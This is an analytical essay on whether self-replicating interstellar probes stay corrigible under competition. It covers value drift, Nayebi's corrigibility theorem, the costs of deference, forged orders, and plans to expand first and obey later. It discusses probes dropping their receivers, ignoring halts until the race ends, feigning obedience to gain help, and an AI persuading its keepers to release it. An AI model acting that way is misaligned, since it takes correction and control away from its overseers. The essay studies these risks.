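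In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme of direct launches, the most distant colony is only two generations from home. As Sandberg summarizes it, a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then repeats the process for the stars around it. He suggests that competition within a civilization might then lead to different strategies from those in Hanson's model.

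Direct launch removes the slow accumulation of small advantages, but a faster rival still arrives first. Sandberg works out when it pays to wait for a better engine. A craft that leaves d years later at speed v₂, instead of now at v₁, still reaches a target at distance L sooner if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

Over a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion shortens the trip by a year. A fleet whose oversight equipment slowed it by that much would arrive a year late, and would lose the galaxy if the first fleet to arrive gets to keep it. But this contest happens only once, between designs that somebody chose before launch.

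Even a fleet bound for other galaxies might stop on the way, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting craft. In figures that Sandberg credits to Armstrong, a probe launched at half the speed of light reaches about 4 billion light-years on a single acceleration, and 86% farther if it stops once every billion years to accelerate again. Stops that far apart allow few generations between galaxies, but there could be many within a galaxy. If probes from two fleets land in the same one and spread from star to star in short hops, they begin a race of thousands of generations there.

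### Copying without errors

The error-correcting codes that Ellery expects could work very well, as simple arithmetic shows. Take a seed whose program is 10¹⁵ bits long, and let radiation corrupt one bit in a million in every stored copy. With one copy, the program arrives with a billion errors. With three copies, the seed can compare them at each position and go with the majority. It then gets a bit wrong only if at least two of the three copies are wrong at that position, which has a probability of about

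3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

That still leaves about 3,000 errors in the whole program. With nine copies, an error requires five to be wrong at the same position, so its probability falls to about 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵, or 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ per bit. If the fleet settled 100 billion star systems and copied the program once for each, the chance of even one wrong bit anywhere in the galaxy would be about 1%. More efficient error-correcting codes can do as well with much less extra storage.

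A seed can also compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the program, and build nothing if the result differs from its parent's. A 256-bit checksum misses about one random error in 10⁷⁷. Several independent processors would have to run the check, because an error that disabled a single checker would go unnoticed.

Checking seeds slows a fleet only slightly. In the worked example, if one seed in a thousand fails the check and shuts itself down, a colony's maximum hop shrinks by 0.002 light-years and the fleet slows by about 0.02%. A rival fleet that skipped the check would need over 4,000 generations to gain one hop, even if all its faulty seeds worked perfectly. The rival would probably gain nothing, because a random error is much more likely to break a factory than to improve it.

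These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that errors occur independently in each copy. A flaw in the copying machinery could put the same mistake into all nine copies, and an enemy who knew the code could write a false program with a valid checksum. The designer can guard against the first problem by using copying machines of different designs and against the second by signing the program with a secret key, but the failure rates of these measures are harder to calculate than the odds of an error caused by a cosmic ray.

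### Changes that a checksum lets through

Error-correcting codes preserve a stored program, but they do not prevent a probe from changing the program on purpose, or the same program from producing different behavior in new circumstances.

Learning is one source of such changes. In the worked example, a colony spends 27 years mining and building, and it will learn things its offspring could use. If it passes these on, it may also pass on habits, such as treating messages from home as noise because none has been useful. The designer could make every seed start from the original program, but then each colony would have to rediscover the same tricks.

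Redesign is more tempting, because a lineage with the harder seeds of the worked example gains a hop on its rivals in about three generations. A fleet that forbids all changes to its program cannot adopt such an improvement when a colony discovers one. It could instead freeze only the parts that hold its goals and its rules for taking orders, and leave the engineering open to change. But a new design may need a new kind of computer, and somebody then has to translate the frozen parts for it. A checksum computed from the translation would not reveal a mistake made in translating.

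A goal can also go wrong even if it is copied without error. Suppose each probe is programmed to obey any order that carries a certain signature. Ten thousand years later the probes still follow this rule exactly, but the government that held the signing key may have collapsed, and the orders may be signed by someone whom the probes were never meant to obey.

In *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), Bainbridge modeled a related process among human colonists, whose cultures changed at random, mostly in matters of little practical value to them. The resulting interstellar civilizations had irregular shapes, left habitable worlds near home uncolonized, and expanded more slowly than some other models predict. For a colony 100 light-years out, obeying orders from home may well have little practical value, since the orders are a century old and nobody comes to enforce them. If so, obedience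 is the kind of trait that drifts most in Bainbridge's model. This drift needs no selection for speed, so a fleet could lose its corrigibility without any part of it moving faster.

### Whether corrigibility reaches the offspring

Nayebi gives the most explicit recent treatment of corrigible successors. His agent has five objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to its human overseer, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He also adopts Soares and colleagues' condition on successors, in a form that covers all the agent's descendants.

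Nayebi's proof assumes inheritance by defining a new agent as one that gets its parent's five objectives unchanged. He says that in practice designers would hard-wire them. His theorem then limits the probability that an agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned the objectives imperfectly. To apply the theorem to probes, an engineer would first have to make the copying of objectives reliable, which is the hard part for any fleet that redesigns itself.

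The guarantee also weakens very quickly with time. The limit on the probability of failure is proportional to the sum

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …,

with one term for each round, where γ is the weight that the agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. The theorem requires each of its safety margins to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the weights on the first four objectives. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The sum therefore grows about ninefold or more with every round. After ten rounds it is over 400 million times as large as after one. The true probability of failure could be far below the limit, but the theorem gives almost no assurance over ten rounds unless the errors in learning and planning are minute, and a probe lineage may go through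 thousands of generations with many rounds in each.

An inspector could check the offspring instead of trusting the copying, but Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops. A procedure that could judge all such agents could also tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that. An inspector can still efficiently check whether an agent will violate corrigibility within a limited number of steps.

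The result is less discouraging for probes than it sounds, because a parent can require its offspring to be exact copies of itself instead of judging arbitrary agents, and comparing two programs bit by bit is easy. Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents as one way around the theorem but thinks people are unlikely to do it. A probe fleet might be an exception, since a single builder can fix the design before launch. The difficulty returns if the fleet allows redesigns, because a parent can't check an altered program by comparing it with its own.

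The more generations there are, the more reliable inheritance has to be. If a colony's offspring lose their corrigibility with probability q, and the lineage never regains it, the chance that a lineage is still corrigible after n generations is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, half the lineages have lost their corrigibility after 69 generations, which is about 410 light-years and 2,700 years in the worked example. To keep 99% of lineages corrigible across the galaxy, q must be below about one in 1.7 million. With only two generations, q can be one in 200. A civilization that wanted its probes to stay corrigible would therefore have a reason to prefer long flights to short hops, apart from any gain in speed.

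### Variation at launch against later mutation

If codes can suppress copying errors so thoroughly, the differences between fleets on launch day may matter more than any that arise later. The experiments on living expansions fit this idea but are weak evidence for it, because they lasted only six to ten generations, too few for new mutations to contribute much. In both beetle experiments the researchers credit variation that the founders already had, and Williams and colleagues state that their results do not bear on new mutations.

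A better test comes from the sideways speed, √(w² − u²), at which a fast lineage moving at w cuts in front of a slower one moving at u. The slower front has a radius of r = ut after t years, so the angle that the fast lineage gains on each side, as the frontier grows from r₀ to r, is

√((w/u)² − 1) × ln(r/r₀).

The gain depends only on the ratio r/r₀, so each time the frontier doubles its distance from home, the fast lineage takes the same additional angle from its neighbors, about 41 degrees in total for the 11% advantage in the worked example. The frontier doubles its distance 14 times between the first landing at 6 light-years and 100,000 light-years, including four times within the first 100 light-years. A variant that appears late has missed most of the doublings and starts from a single colony.

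The table compares two ways a faster variant can enter the race. In the first, a whole fleet has the advantage from launch and begins with half of the frontier. In the second, everyone starts equally slow and one colony acquires the advantage at some distance from home. The entries give the variant's share of the frontier at 100,000 light-years, assuming a flat, uniform galaxy with home at the center and ignoring chance.

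| Shortfall of the slower lineage | Present at launch | Arises at 100 light-years | Arises at 1,000 | Arises at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | All | All | 76% | 38% |
| 1% | 94% | 31% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

If one fleet has an 11% speed advantage at launch, it cuts the slower fleet off from the frontier about 125 light-years from home. If the same advantage first appears in a single colony 100 light-years out, the slower fleet isn't cut off until about 43,000 light-years. When the advantage arises matters even more for small differences, and a fleet that is only 0.1% slower still holds over a third of the frontier at the far side of the galaxy.

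How often late variants appear also matters. Barlow counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each star received one colony, about one founding in 15,000 would have to produce a faster variant for us to expect one by that distance. With nine-fold redundancy, random copying errors would occur far less often than that. Learning and redesign might easily exceed that rate, in which case many colonies would speed up independently and each take a share of the frontier.

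The claim therefore holds for copying errors and for small advantages that arise rarely, but not for large improvements. If a colony 10,000 light-years from home discovered the harder seeds from the worked example and shared them only with its descendants, it and its descendants would hold about 85% of the frontier by 100,000 light-years. If the same redesign had also removed the receiver, most of the frontier would be unable to receive messages, even though every probe was corrigible at launch.

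## What deferring to others costs a probe

The speed a lineage gains by dropping its receiver depends mostly on how it used the messages. A builder who wants a probe to defer must make it do five separate things: listen for messages, check who sent them, ask before it launches, obey an order to halt, and leave part of its oasis unused so that later orders can still affect how that part is used.

Several of these acts use resources that the colony could have put into seeds. In the worked example, a colony that gives up a share φ of its resources can afford hops of only

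x = 6 ln(s/10) + 2 ln(1 − φ).

If it then leaves at the best time, the wave speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

w/c = 1/(2 + 4.53(1 − φ)^(−1/3)).

A lineage slows by 0.23% if it gives up 1% of its resources, by 2.4% if it gives up 10%, and by 15% if it gives up half.

### Listening

A seed doesn't have to carry a large dish. It can carry the plans and build the dish at the oasis. Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, work out how much data such equipment could send between stars. They favor X-rays with a wavelength of about a nanometer, close to the shortest that a physical mirror can focus. The data rate in bits per second is then roughly

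D_t² D_r² P/d²,

where D_t and D_r are the diameters of the sending and receiving mirrors in meters, P is the power in watts, and d is the distance in parsecs, of 3.26 light-years each. With ten-meter mirrors and a megawatt of power, a parent could send its offspring 6 light-years away about 3 billion bits per second. A seed program of 10¹⁵ bits would take four days. Over 1,000 light-years, the same equipment would need three centuries for the program, but only five minutes for an order as long as a book.

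Running that transmitter for the colony's 27-year stay takes about as much energy as accelerating 60 grams to half the speed of light. A colony that launches 20 seeds of a tonne each could easily spare that energy. If seeds are as small as pollen grains, which Hanson allows, a ten-meter mirror for listening would outweigh all of them together, and listening might take a large share of the colony's resources.

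The data rates are optimistic. Hippke and Forgan put the best wavelength for 2017 technology at about 193 nanometers, which would lower the rates by a factor of about 200. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) points out that such rates are physical limits, and that engineers would still have to solve problems of propulsion, precision optics, power and station-keeping. But a star's gravity can focus a signal. Hippke (2020), in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*, puts the gain at about a billionfold, with equipment only meters across. For a star like the Sun, the receiver would have to sit at least 546 times as far from the star as the Earth is from the Sun.

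Addressing the message is harder than powering it. An Earth-like orbit around the nearest star is about a thousand times wider than the X-ray beam of a one-meter telescope, so the sender has to predict the receiver's position years ahead. A sender at home also doesn't know which of a colony's 20 seeds survived. Each offspring can more easily report to its parent, which can store orders from home and pass them on. But a chain of single hops over 1,000 light-years passes through about 166 colonies, and if each has a 1% chance of being silent, an order gets through only 19% of the time. Colonies would need spare routes, or transmitters strong enough to reach past a silent neighbor.

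### Asking before launch

Suppose a colony sends its question on landing, the authority answers at once, and the colony keeps growing at the rate in the worked example while it waits. The answer takes two years for every light-year of distance. An answer from the colony's parent, 6 light-years back, takes 12 years, and one from its grandparent takes 24. Neither delays the colony, which needs 27 years on the ground anyway.

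The table shows what happens when the authority is farther away, assuming it stays the same distance behind the front. The last column covers colonies that stop growing after 27 years and so still hop only 6 light-years.

| Distance to authority (light-years) | Answer arrives after | Wave speed | Slowdown | Slowdown without further growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 years | 0.153c | None | None |
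| 18 | 36 years | 0.150c | 2% | 18% |
| 27 | 54 years | 0.136c | 11% | 41% |
| 100 | 200 years | 0.076c | 50% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 0.015c | 90% | 98% |

These are illustrations, and the last row stretches the assumptions furthest. It assumes that a colony keeps growing for 2,000 years and has the resources for 8 million seeds, which may be more than an oasis can supply. If growth stopped at 27 years, the loss of speed would be fiftyfold instead of tenfold.

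Consulting a fixed home takes longer with every hop because each new colony is farther away. If every colony had to ask home before launching, the fleet would take about 36,000 years to get 1,000 light-years out, even with continued growth, compared with 6,500 years if no colony asked.

The longer a probe must stay in a system before its first offspring leaves, the farther away it can consult an authority without losing time. In Freitas's design, the first offspring leaves about 1,000 years after landing, so the probe could consult anyone within 500 light-years without delay. Barlow's probes, which also stop for 1,000 years, could do the same.

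The delay also depends on when a colony asks. If the colony in the worked example finds something unexpected in year 20 and asks its parent, it has to wait until year 32 for an answer, which slows that generation by about 1%. Questions sent by year 15 don't slow it.

Someone also has to be at the parent colony to answer when the question arrives, 18 years after its seeds left. In his later chapter, Hanson expects colonists who care only about the race to leave empty colonies behind. He also thinks selection works only weakly against leaving a few colonists in place. In the worked example, leaving a caretaker with 1% of the colony's resources, a fifth of what one seed requires, slows the lineage by 0.23%.

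### Halts and unspent oases

Being willing to halt doesn't put a probe at a disadvantage until somebody orders a halt. Until then, a fleet could stay willing for a thousand generations without losing speed, so selection could not act against that willingness.

How far a halt sets a lineage back depends on what has to stop. If everything stops for ten years, the lineage ends up 1.5 light-years behind where it would have been. If only launches are forbidden, the colony can use the ten years to build more seeds and then make a longer hop, which reduces the loss to about 0.2 light-years. A seed already in flight cannot obey until it arrives.

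A permanent halt is different because the colonies that obey it stop expanding for good. Suppose a fleet has filled a region 100 light-years in radius when home orders it to stop, and one colony on the edge misses the order because its receiver is broken. That colony's descendants could travel around the region through the unsettled space outside it in about 2,000 years. After that, the entire frontier would belong to colonies that may have inherited the fault.

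Leaving part of an oasis unused slows colonists only if they could have used that part in time, so a rule to spare the slow-growing resources would not slow them. At least in Hanson's mathematics, colonists at the leading edge also fly past many oases on each hop, and could leave some of them untouched by landing on others nearby. But a rule that protects a tenth of the fast-growing material at every stop slows the fleet by 2.4%.

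### When an order from home arrives

Orders that need no question still have to catch up with the front. Suppose the front leaves home at speed w and home sends an order t years later. If the order arrives τ years after departure, it has traveled for τ − t years at the speed of light and covered the same distance as the front, so c(τ − t) = wτ. Therefore

τ = t/(1 − w/c).

In the worked example, an order sent from home in year t reaches the front in year 1.18t. An order sent in year 1,000 arrives in year 1,181, when the front is 181 light-years out. If the front moves at 0.9c, the arrival year is 10t, so the same order arrives in year 10,000.

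Colonies keep launching probes while an order from home is in transit. The example fleet goes through between four and five generations in that time, and 39% of the volume it holds when the order arrives was still empty when home sent the order. If the front advanced at 0.9c, the figure would be 99.9%. Home also has to decide using old information. In year 1,000, its latest report from the front dates from year 867, and that report is 314 years old by the time an order based on it arrives.

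On the scale of galaxies, cosmic expansion eventually cuts contact. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light can still cover, about 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. Distances here are measured with the expansion of space factored out. A probe moving at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the budget in reaching a galaxy at distance R, and each signal between there and home uses another R. The farthest galaxy that can exchange n signals with home therefore lies at

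R_n = 16.6v/(1 + vn) billion light-years.

The region close enough to exchange n one-way signals with home makes up 1/(1 + vn)³ of the civilization's final volume, where v is the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Reporting home takes one signal, and getting an answer takes two. If the front moves at half the speed of light, colonies in 30% of the final volume can report home, and those in 12.5% can get an answer. At 0.9c, only 15% can report and 5% can get an answer, so a fleet that settled only where home could answer would give up 95% of the volume it could reach.

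Colonies beyond that distance can still receive orders sent early enough, but home cannot reply to their reports. Within a galaxy there is no such cutoff. The nearest large galaxy that will eventually drift away from ours is about 6 million light-years off, and Olson calculates that about 2,770 signals could pass back and forth before contact ends. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that groups of galaxies will become isolated from one another in about 150 billion years, and concludes that a civilization would have to set its outposts on a good course before then. He cautions that these limits may not hold if the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating.

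### Forged orders and conflicting authorities

A rival with a large mirror and a megawatt of power could send a probe a forged order to halt, and stopping a competitor would be worth far more to the rival than the electricity. A probe can detect the forgery by checking the order's digital signature, which takes a fraction of a second and almost no equipment. Probes need only the key that verifies orders, so a rival that captures a probe does not learn how to sign orders.

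Asking a parent for orders saves time, but every colony with offspring must then hold a signing key that someone might steal. The builders could limit the damage by making each key valid only for the holder's own offspring. A rival that captured one colony could then mislead that colony's offspring directly, but it could mislead later descendants only if the offspring passed on the false orders.

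A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether it is safe to run. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, examine this risk in messages from aliens. A complex message needs a computer to display or decompress it, and it may contain harmful code. Even the typesetting language mathematicians use for equations is a full programming language. They doubt that isolating the computer would help, because an AI in the message might persuade its keepers to release it. They still consider the danger very small and favor reading such messages. A probe that receives messages from a known authority is safer, but it would face a similar risk if someone had stolen the authority's key or corrupted its files.

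The safest channel accepts only orders from a short list that the builders wrote before launch, such as "stop launching" or "use plan 4". A forger can then do no more harm than the worst order on the list would, but home can correct only the mistakes that the builders foresaw. If the channel also accepts new programs, home can repair almost anything, but a successful forger could make the probe do almost anything.

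Builders can limit the damage from a forged halt order by making every halt expire after, say, ten years unless someone renews it. One forged order then sets the fleet back by at most 1.5 light-years. But rivals could jam the renewals of a genuine halt, and the fleet would resume launching. If the probes instead stopped whenever they heard nothing, jamming alone would halt them. The builders have to choose between these rules before launch.

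Genuine orders can also conflict. A colony 181 light-years from home might receive a 181-year-old order from home and an opposite, 6-year-old order from its parent. The parent knows more about local conditions, but home may know why the whole fleet should stop. Always obeying home would leave the colony acting on old information, while always obeying the newest order would in practice put the parent in charge.

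Obeying every halt does not work if there are many authorities. Suppose each one independently orders a ten-year halt once every thousand years on average. A colony is then free to launch 99% of the time with one authority, but only 37% of the time with a hundred. If all of them must agree instead, a single corrupted authority can block every correction.

Ord warns that a war or a harmful ideology can spread between outposts in different galaxies as long as they remain in contact. Isolation removes that risk but also any chance of correction.

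### What the messages bring back

Messages can also make a fleet faster. Older colonies that keep improving their designs can send the new ones forward. A design sent from 100 light-years behind the front catches up after 118 years, or three generations. In the worked example, a receiver that takes 1% of a colony's resources is worth building if the new designs reduce the share of seeds lost per light-year by about a third of one percent. Even without new designs, as in Hanson's later chapter, colonies may send power and information to seeds in flight and use observatories to choose better landing places.

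None of this requires corrigibility. An uncorrigible probe can accept a better engine from its relatives while refusing any change to its goals. It runs the same risk of installing a harmful program, because a design is a complex message that is hard to check.

Having others repair drifted goals is an advantage more specific to corrigible probes. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that more accurate copying takes longer, so even the best design allows some errors, which build up until later generations can no longer reproduce. If so, outside repair would keep a lineage alive. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes remove the problem, and for random errors they cause almost no delay. An uncorrigible probe can also restore its program from a relative's copy.

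But restoring a probe's original goals does not help if those goals were wrong. Nayebi presents corrigibility as an alternative to writing all of human morality into a machine, and the same reasoning applies to a probe whose builders misjudged what they wanted. They can change its goals later only if it is corrigible. That matters greatly to the people at home, but it makes the probe faster only if the faulty goals were slowing it down.

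Coordinating with neighbors is more useful in the race. If relatives have already taken the oases of 10% of the seeds that survive the flight, the effect is the same as giving up 10% of the colony's resources. Avoiding this loss would make the lineage about 2.4% faster. Colonies less than 13 light-years apart can send each other launch plans and get a reply within their normal stay. Seeds at the very edge should rarely arrive at a taken oasis, so most of the benefit goes to colonies slightly farther back.

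This is the advantage of the cooperating threads of related colonies in Hanson's chapter. A thread meets congestion only where it borders outsiders, so wide threads benefit most. In a round thread with a radius of 60 light-years, 19% of the frontier lies within one 6-light-year hop of outsiders, compared with only 2% for a radius of 600 light-years.

Threads also keep out predators, but that protection adds little at the edge. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* argues that probes that prey on other probes must also stop to reproduce, so they cannot overtake a front that is moving away in every direction. Predators that stop less often might catch the front in one direction, but not in all. Farther back, Ellery expects predator and prey numbers to rise and fall in cycles without the prey dying out.

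The probes in a thread also have to recognize one another. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests that a probe could treat another as its own kind if their designs differ by less than some limit. A strict limit would exclude relatives that had adopted a better engine, while a loose one might admit probes whose goals had changed.

Uncorrigible probes could also form threads if they shared a rule for dividing up the oases ahead and could recognize one another. Selection for threads therefore favors deference to neighbors, but not obedience to home.

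Probes that don't defer might still miss one benefit, because older colonies could send designs or power only to probes that had proved their obedience. But the proof would take time to reach those colonies, a dishonest probe could obey until it had what it wanted, and the help would have to outweigh the disadvantages of obeying.

### Which costs a fleet could survive

If two fleets each start with half of the frontier and differ only in that one defers, the geometry of fast and slow fronts determines what share of the frontier the deferring fleet still holds at 100,000 light-years. The table assumes a flat galaxy, ignores chance, and leaves out any benefit to the deferring fleet that its rival could also obtain.

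| Form of deference | Slowdown | Frontier still held |
|---|---|---|
| Listening and checking signatures, for 0.01% of resources | 0.002% | 48% |
| Asking the parent, with a caretaker that takes 1% of resources | 0.23% | 29% |
| Stopping all work for ten years in every thousand | 1% | 6% |
| Leaving a tenth of the fast-growing material | 2.4% | None beyond about 6,600 light-years |
| Asking an authority 27 light-years back | 11% | None beyond about 125 light-years |

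A deferring fleet slowed by more than about 1.3% loses its whole frontier before it reaches the far side of the galaxy. Waiting for home before each launch, obeying a permanent halt that rivals ignore, and leaving large amounts of fast-growing material all slow it by much more than that. Selection barely affects listening, checking signatures, or rare, short halts. Asking a parent questions can also survive selection if the caretaker who answers them uses few resources. A deferring fleet could still take orders from home, as long as it didn't wait for them.

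## Whether corrigible probes can expand first and defer later

A fleet that obeys orders when they arrive but doesn't wait for them could go further and postpone all deference until the race is over. It could copy its fastest rival's behavior while there are empty oases left to win, then start serving its builders' purposes.

### A payload of one part in a trillion

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued for a plan of this kind in a September 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could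 expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then spend resources on happy lives.

In the meantime, the plan only requires them to store some extra instructions. Every probe needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which together might fill many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Instructions for what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that. Engines, shielding and factory equipment probably weigh far more than the data, so Shulman put the slowdown at perhaps one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts, which would matter much less than random differences in the spacing of stars.

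The worked example supports Shulman. A lineage that is slower by one part in a trillion needs about 6 trillion light-years to fall one hop behind, and light that leaves home today can never cover more than about 16.6 billion. If the flat geometry of the earlier sections applied out to 10 billion light-years, the slower fleet would lose roughly a thousandth of one percent of the frontier. Even if Shulman's figure were too low by a factor of ten million, a fleet that began with half the frontier would still hold about 47% of it. He accepts that any slowdown would be fatal if there were no limit on how far probes could spread, because the faster probes would eventually enclose the slower ones.

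Shulman mentions that the payload could either spell out what the probes should eventually build or simply require them to obey orders that travel behind the frontier. Either instruction takes up very little storage. A probe that wants to create happy lives will protect that goal throughout the race, and for the same reason it will resist anyone who tries to change it. Home can still correct a probe that has to obey later orders, but the probe has no reason to protect that instruction unless it cares about staying correctable. An agent built to the shutdown design of Soares and colleagues lacks that concern, so it would leave the receiver off its offspring to save a little mass.

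Replying in the comments, Hanson agreed that whoever controls a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of the resources that the race leaves unburned. But they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis only after it has fallen too far behind to matter in the race. He wrote that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He is right about probes that copy themselves exactly, since error-correcting codes can preserve an instruction to be patient as well as any other, but his answer is weaker for probes that learn and redesign themselves.

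Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay for the payload, because it does nothing for the builders and a probe without it is easier to make. Shulman replied that it is hard to rally people around pure replicators, while supporters of probes with a payload can promise defense, scientific information and perhaps resources sent back from nearby stars. If so, the people who pay for the launch will probably want probes that still take instructions. A third commenter found it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, who would know better what they want. That is a good objection to a fixed list of goals and a reason to choose a payload that takes orders from later people instead.

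### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's plan is an instance of a more general idea, which Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that he will do at least as well as his opponent because he could adopt the opponent's strategy. Christiano wanted to state the assumption clearly because other arguments rely on it, and he did not claim that it is true.

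Wei Dai objected in the comments that corrigibility and competitiveness are in fundamental tension. People make mistakes when they plan for the long term, and an AI that respects their short-term wishes will act on those mistakes. It will do worse than an AI that plans for itself, especially if rivals are looking for errors to exploit. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

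Christiano replied that he meant something closer to an instruction to acquire influence that the person can use later, and to make sure the person stays in control of it. He did not mean narrow wishes such as "start a car company". Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow wishes in mind when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow wishes were for AIs he proposed to use only as steps in training. He said the AI that people deployed would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much about the value of resources as any hostile AI did.

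For probes, the disagreement depends on how broad the order is. It is easy to check whether a probe has obeyed "Settle this star, report, and wait," but a fleet that follows that order loses the race. "Win as much territory as you can and keep it available to us" lets a probe race at full speed without disobeying. However, people at home cannot tell whether they would approve of its methods until long after it has used them. Under Christiano's answer, a corrigible probe could therefore keep up, but people would have to rely on it to interpret a broad order correctly for centuries at a time.

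### Rivals with locust values

Strategy-stealing also depends on what the rivals want. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two ways competition can destroy what people value. In the first, every party would prefer a slower and less wasteful race but none dares to slow down alone, so they could all gain from an agreement. In the second, one party's values give it an advantage in the race, and an agreement would not help because that party likes the race as it is.

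His main example of the second is a rival with locust values, which favor growth and consumption for their own sake. He contrasts it with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal. The paperclip maximizer wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, so it would regret burning one to reach the next 1% faster, while a locust would burn it gladly. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy later must either burn it too or let the locust get ahead.

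Carlsmith concedes that the example is slightly unfair, because he has picked the competitor that breaks the assumption. Perhaps nobody will ever build a locust. But he suspects that competition pushes agents toward locust values, since an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge over one that values it only as a means. Hanson's model raises a similar concern, because colonists at the leading edge turn everything they can into speed, whatever they value. Over many generations, a lineage might stop distinguishing this strategy from its purpose.

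An uncorrigible rival could also be a fleet with a fixed, benevolent goal. Such a fleet can race as fast as locusts if it puts off pursuing its goal, and it might even agree to slow down, because it has a later use for the resources. A corrigible fleet has to match the speed of both kinds of rival, but it can hope for an agreement only with the benevolent kind.

### Where copying falls short

Carlsmith also lists several less exotic ways good values could be a handicap. Some of them can handicap corrigible probes even when no rival has locust values.

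A rival may be willing to lie, cheat or steal when a better-behaved agent is not. A corrigible probe must not deceive its authority, but being honest with it hardly slows the probe. Hanson thinks colonies at the leading edge will have little to do with one another, so a ban on raiding or deceiving other fleets would also be only a small disadvantage there. The ban would be a bigger disadvantage before launch and behind the edge, where fleets may bargain or fight over oases.

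The more serious asymmetry is that a corrigible fleet answers to an authority whom others can influence. This combines two factors Carlsmith mentions, unique vulnerabilities and differences in how easily people can be persuaded. A digital signature protects the fleet from forged orders, but not from a rival that persuades the people who hold the key to order a halt. The corrigible fleet cannot do the same, because nobody can halt the rival's probes.

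**Spending against value drift.** Some agents may not care what their descendants value, so they can skip the work of keeping those values fixed. Checking seeds for copying errors barely slows expansion, so skipping it gains them little. Redesigns can put a careful fleet further behind. Suppose a colony discovers the harder seeds of the worked example. If a careful fleet spends one extra generation making sure the new design still obeys orders, it falls about 3 light-years behind a rival that adopts the design at once. If it can't convince itself and never adopts the design, it will travel 35% slower than the rival.

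A fleet that cares only about speed doesn't have to check its redesigns for faults, because any probes they slow down fall behind and stop mattering at the frontier. A corrigible fleet has to look for probes that a redesign has made unresponsive to correction, because those probes can still expand as fast as the rest.

Agents that reflect less can act sooner, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Suppose two fleets start 10 light-years apart and both expand at 0.153c. If the first spends 30 years thinking about its goals before it launches, it ends up with about 35% of a flat frontier instead of half. If it spends 66 years, it gets nothing, because the second fleet has already reached the first fleet's starting point.

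Falling behind could do even more harm to a competitor while industry is still growing near the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a race to build a swarm of solar collectors in which a competitor who starts four years late must invest about 80 times as much to catch up. The same essay gives humanity only a 10% to 30% chance of working through the hard moral questions about what a galactic civilization should aim for. It warns that making large-scale expansion a goal before that work is done risks squandering vast resources on mistaken values. Ord has recommended a long reflection on such questions before anyone leaves for the stars.

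Corrigibility is an advantage in this race. A cautious builder whose probes can't be corrected after launch has to settle their goals beforehand, and may lose the frontier to rivals in the meantime. A builder of corrigible probes can launch at once, work out the goals later and send them to the probes. The advantage disappears if the builder also makes the probes cautious enough to stop whenever they are unsure.

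The fastest strategy might involve suffering or destroy something irreplaceable. One of Shulman's commenters asked whether probes might suffer, for example by feeling starved whenever they ran out of energy. Shulman thought this would matter little compared with the happy lives created later, because engines, fuel and shielding leave little room in a probe for computation. But suppose the fastest factories required minds that suffer, and a humane design needed 10% more resources per seed. A fleet that used the humane design would slow by over 2% and lose its whole frontier within about 7,000 light-years of home. A fleet that copied its rival would keep its half of the frontier but cause suffering in every system it settled, which no later order could undo.

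### A switch that nobody has tried

A probe that ignores every order until the race is over fails Soares and colleagues' first condition for corrigibility, because it does not tolerate attempts to turn it off. It may be programmed to obey later, but during the race it behaves exactly like an incorrigible probe, and no one at home can stop it.

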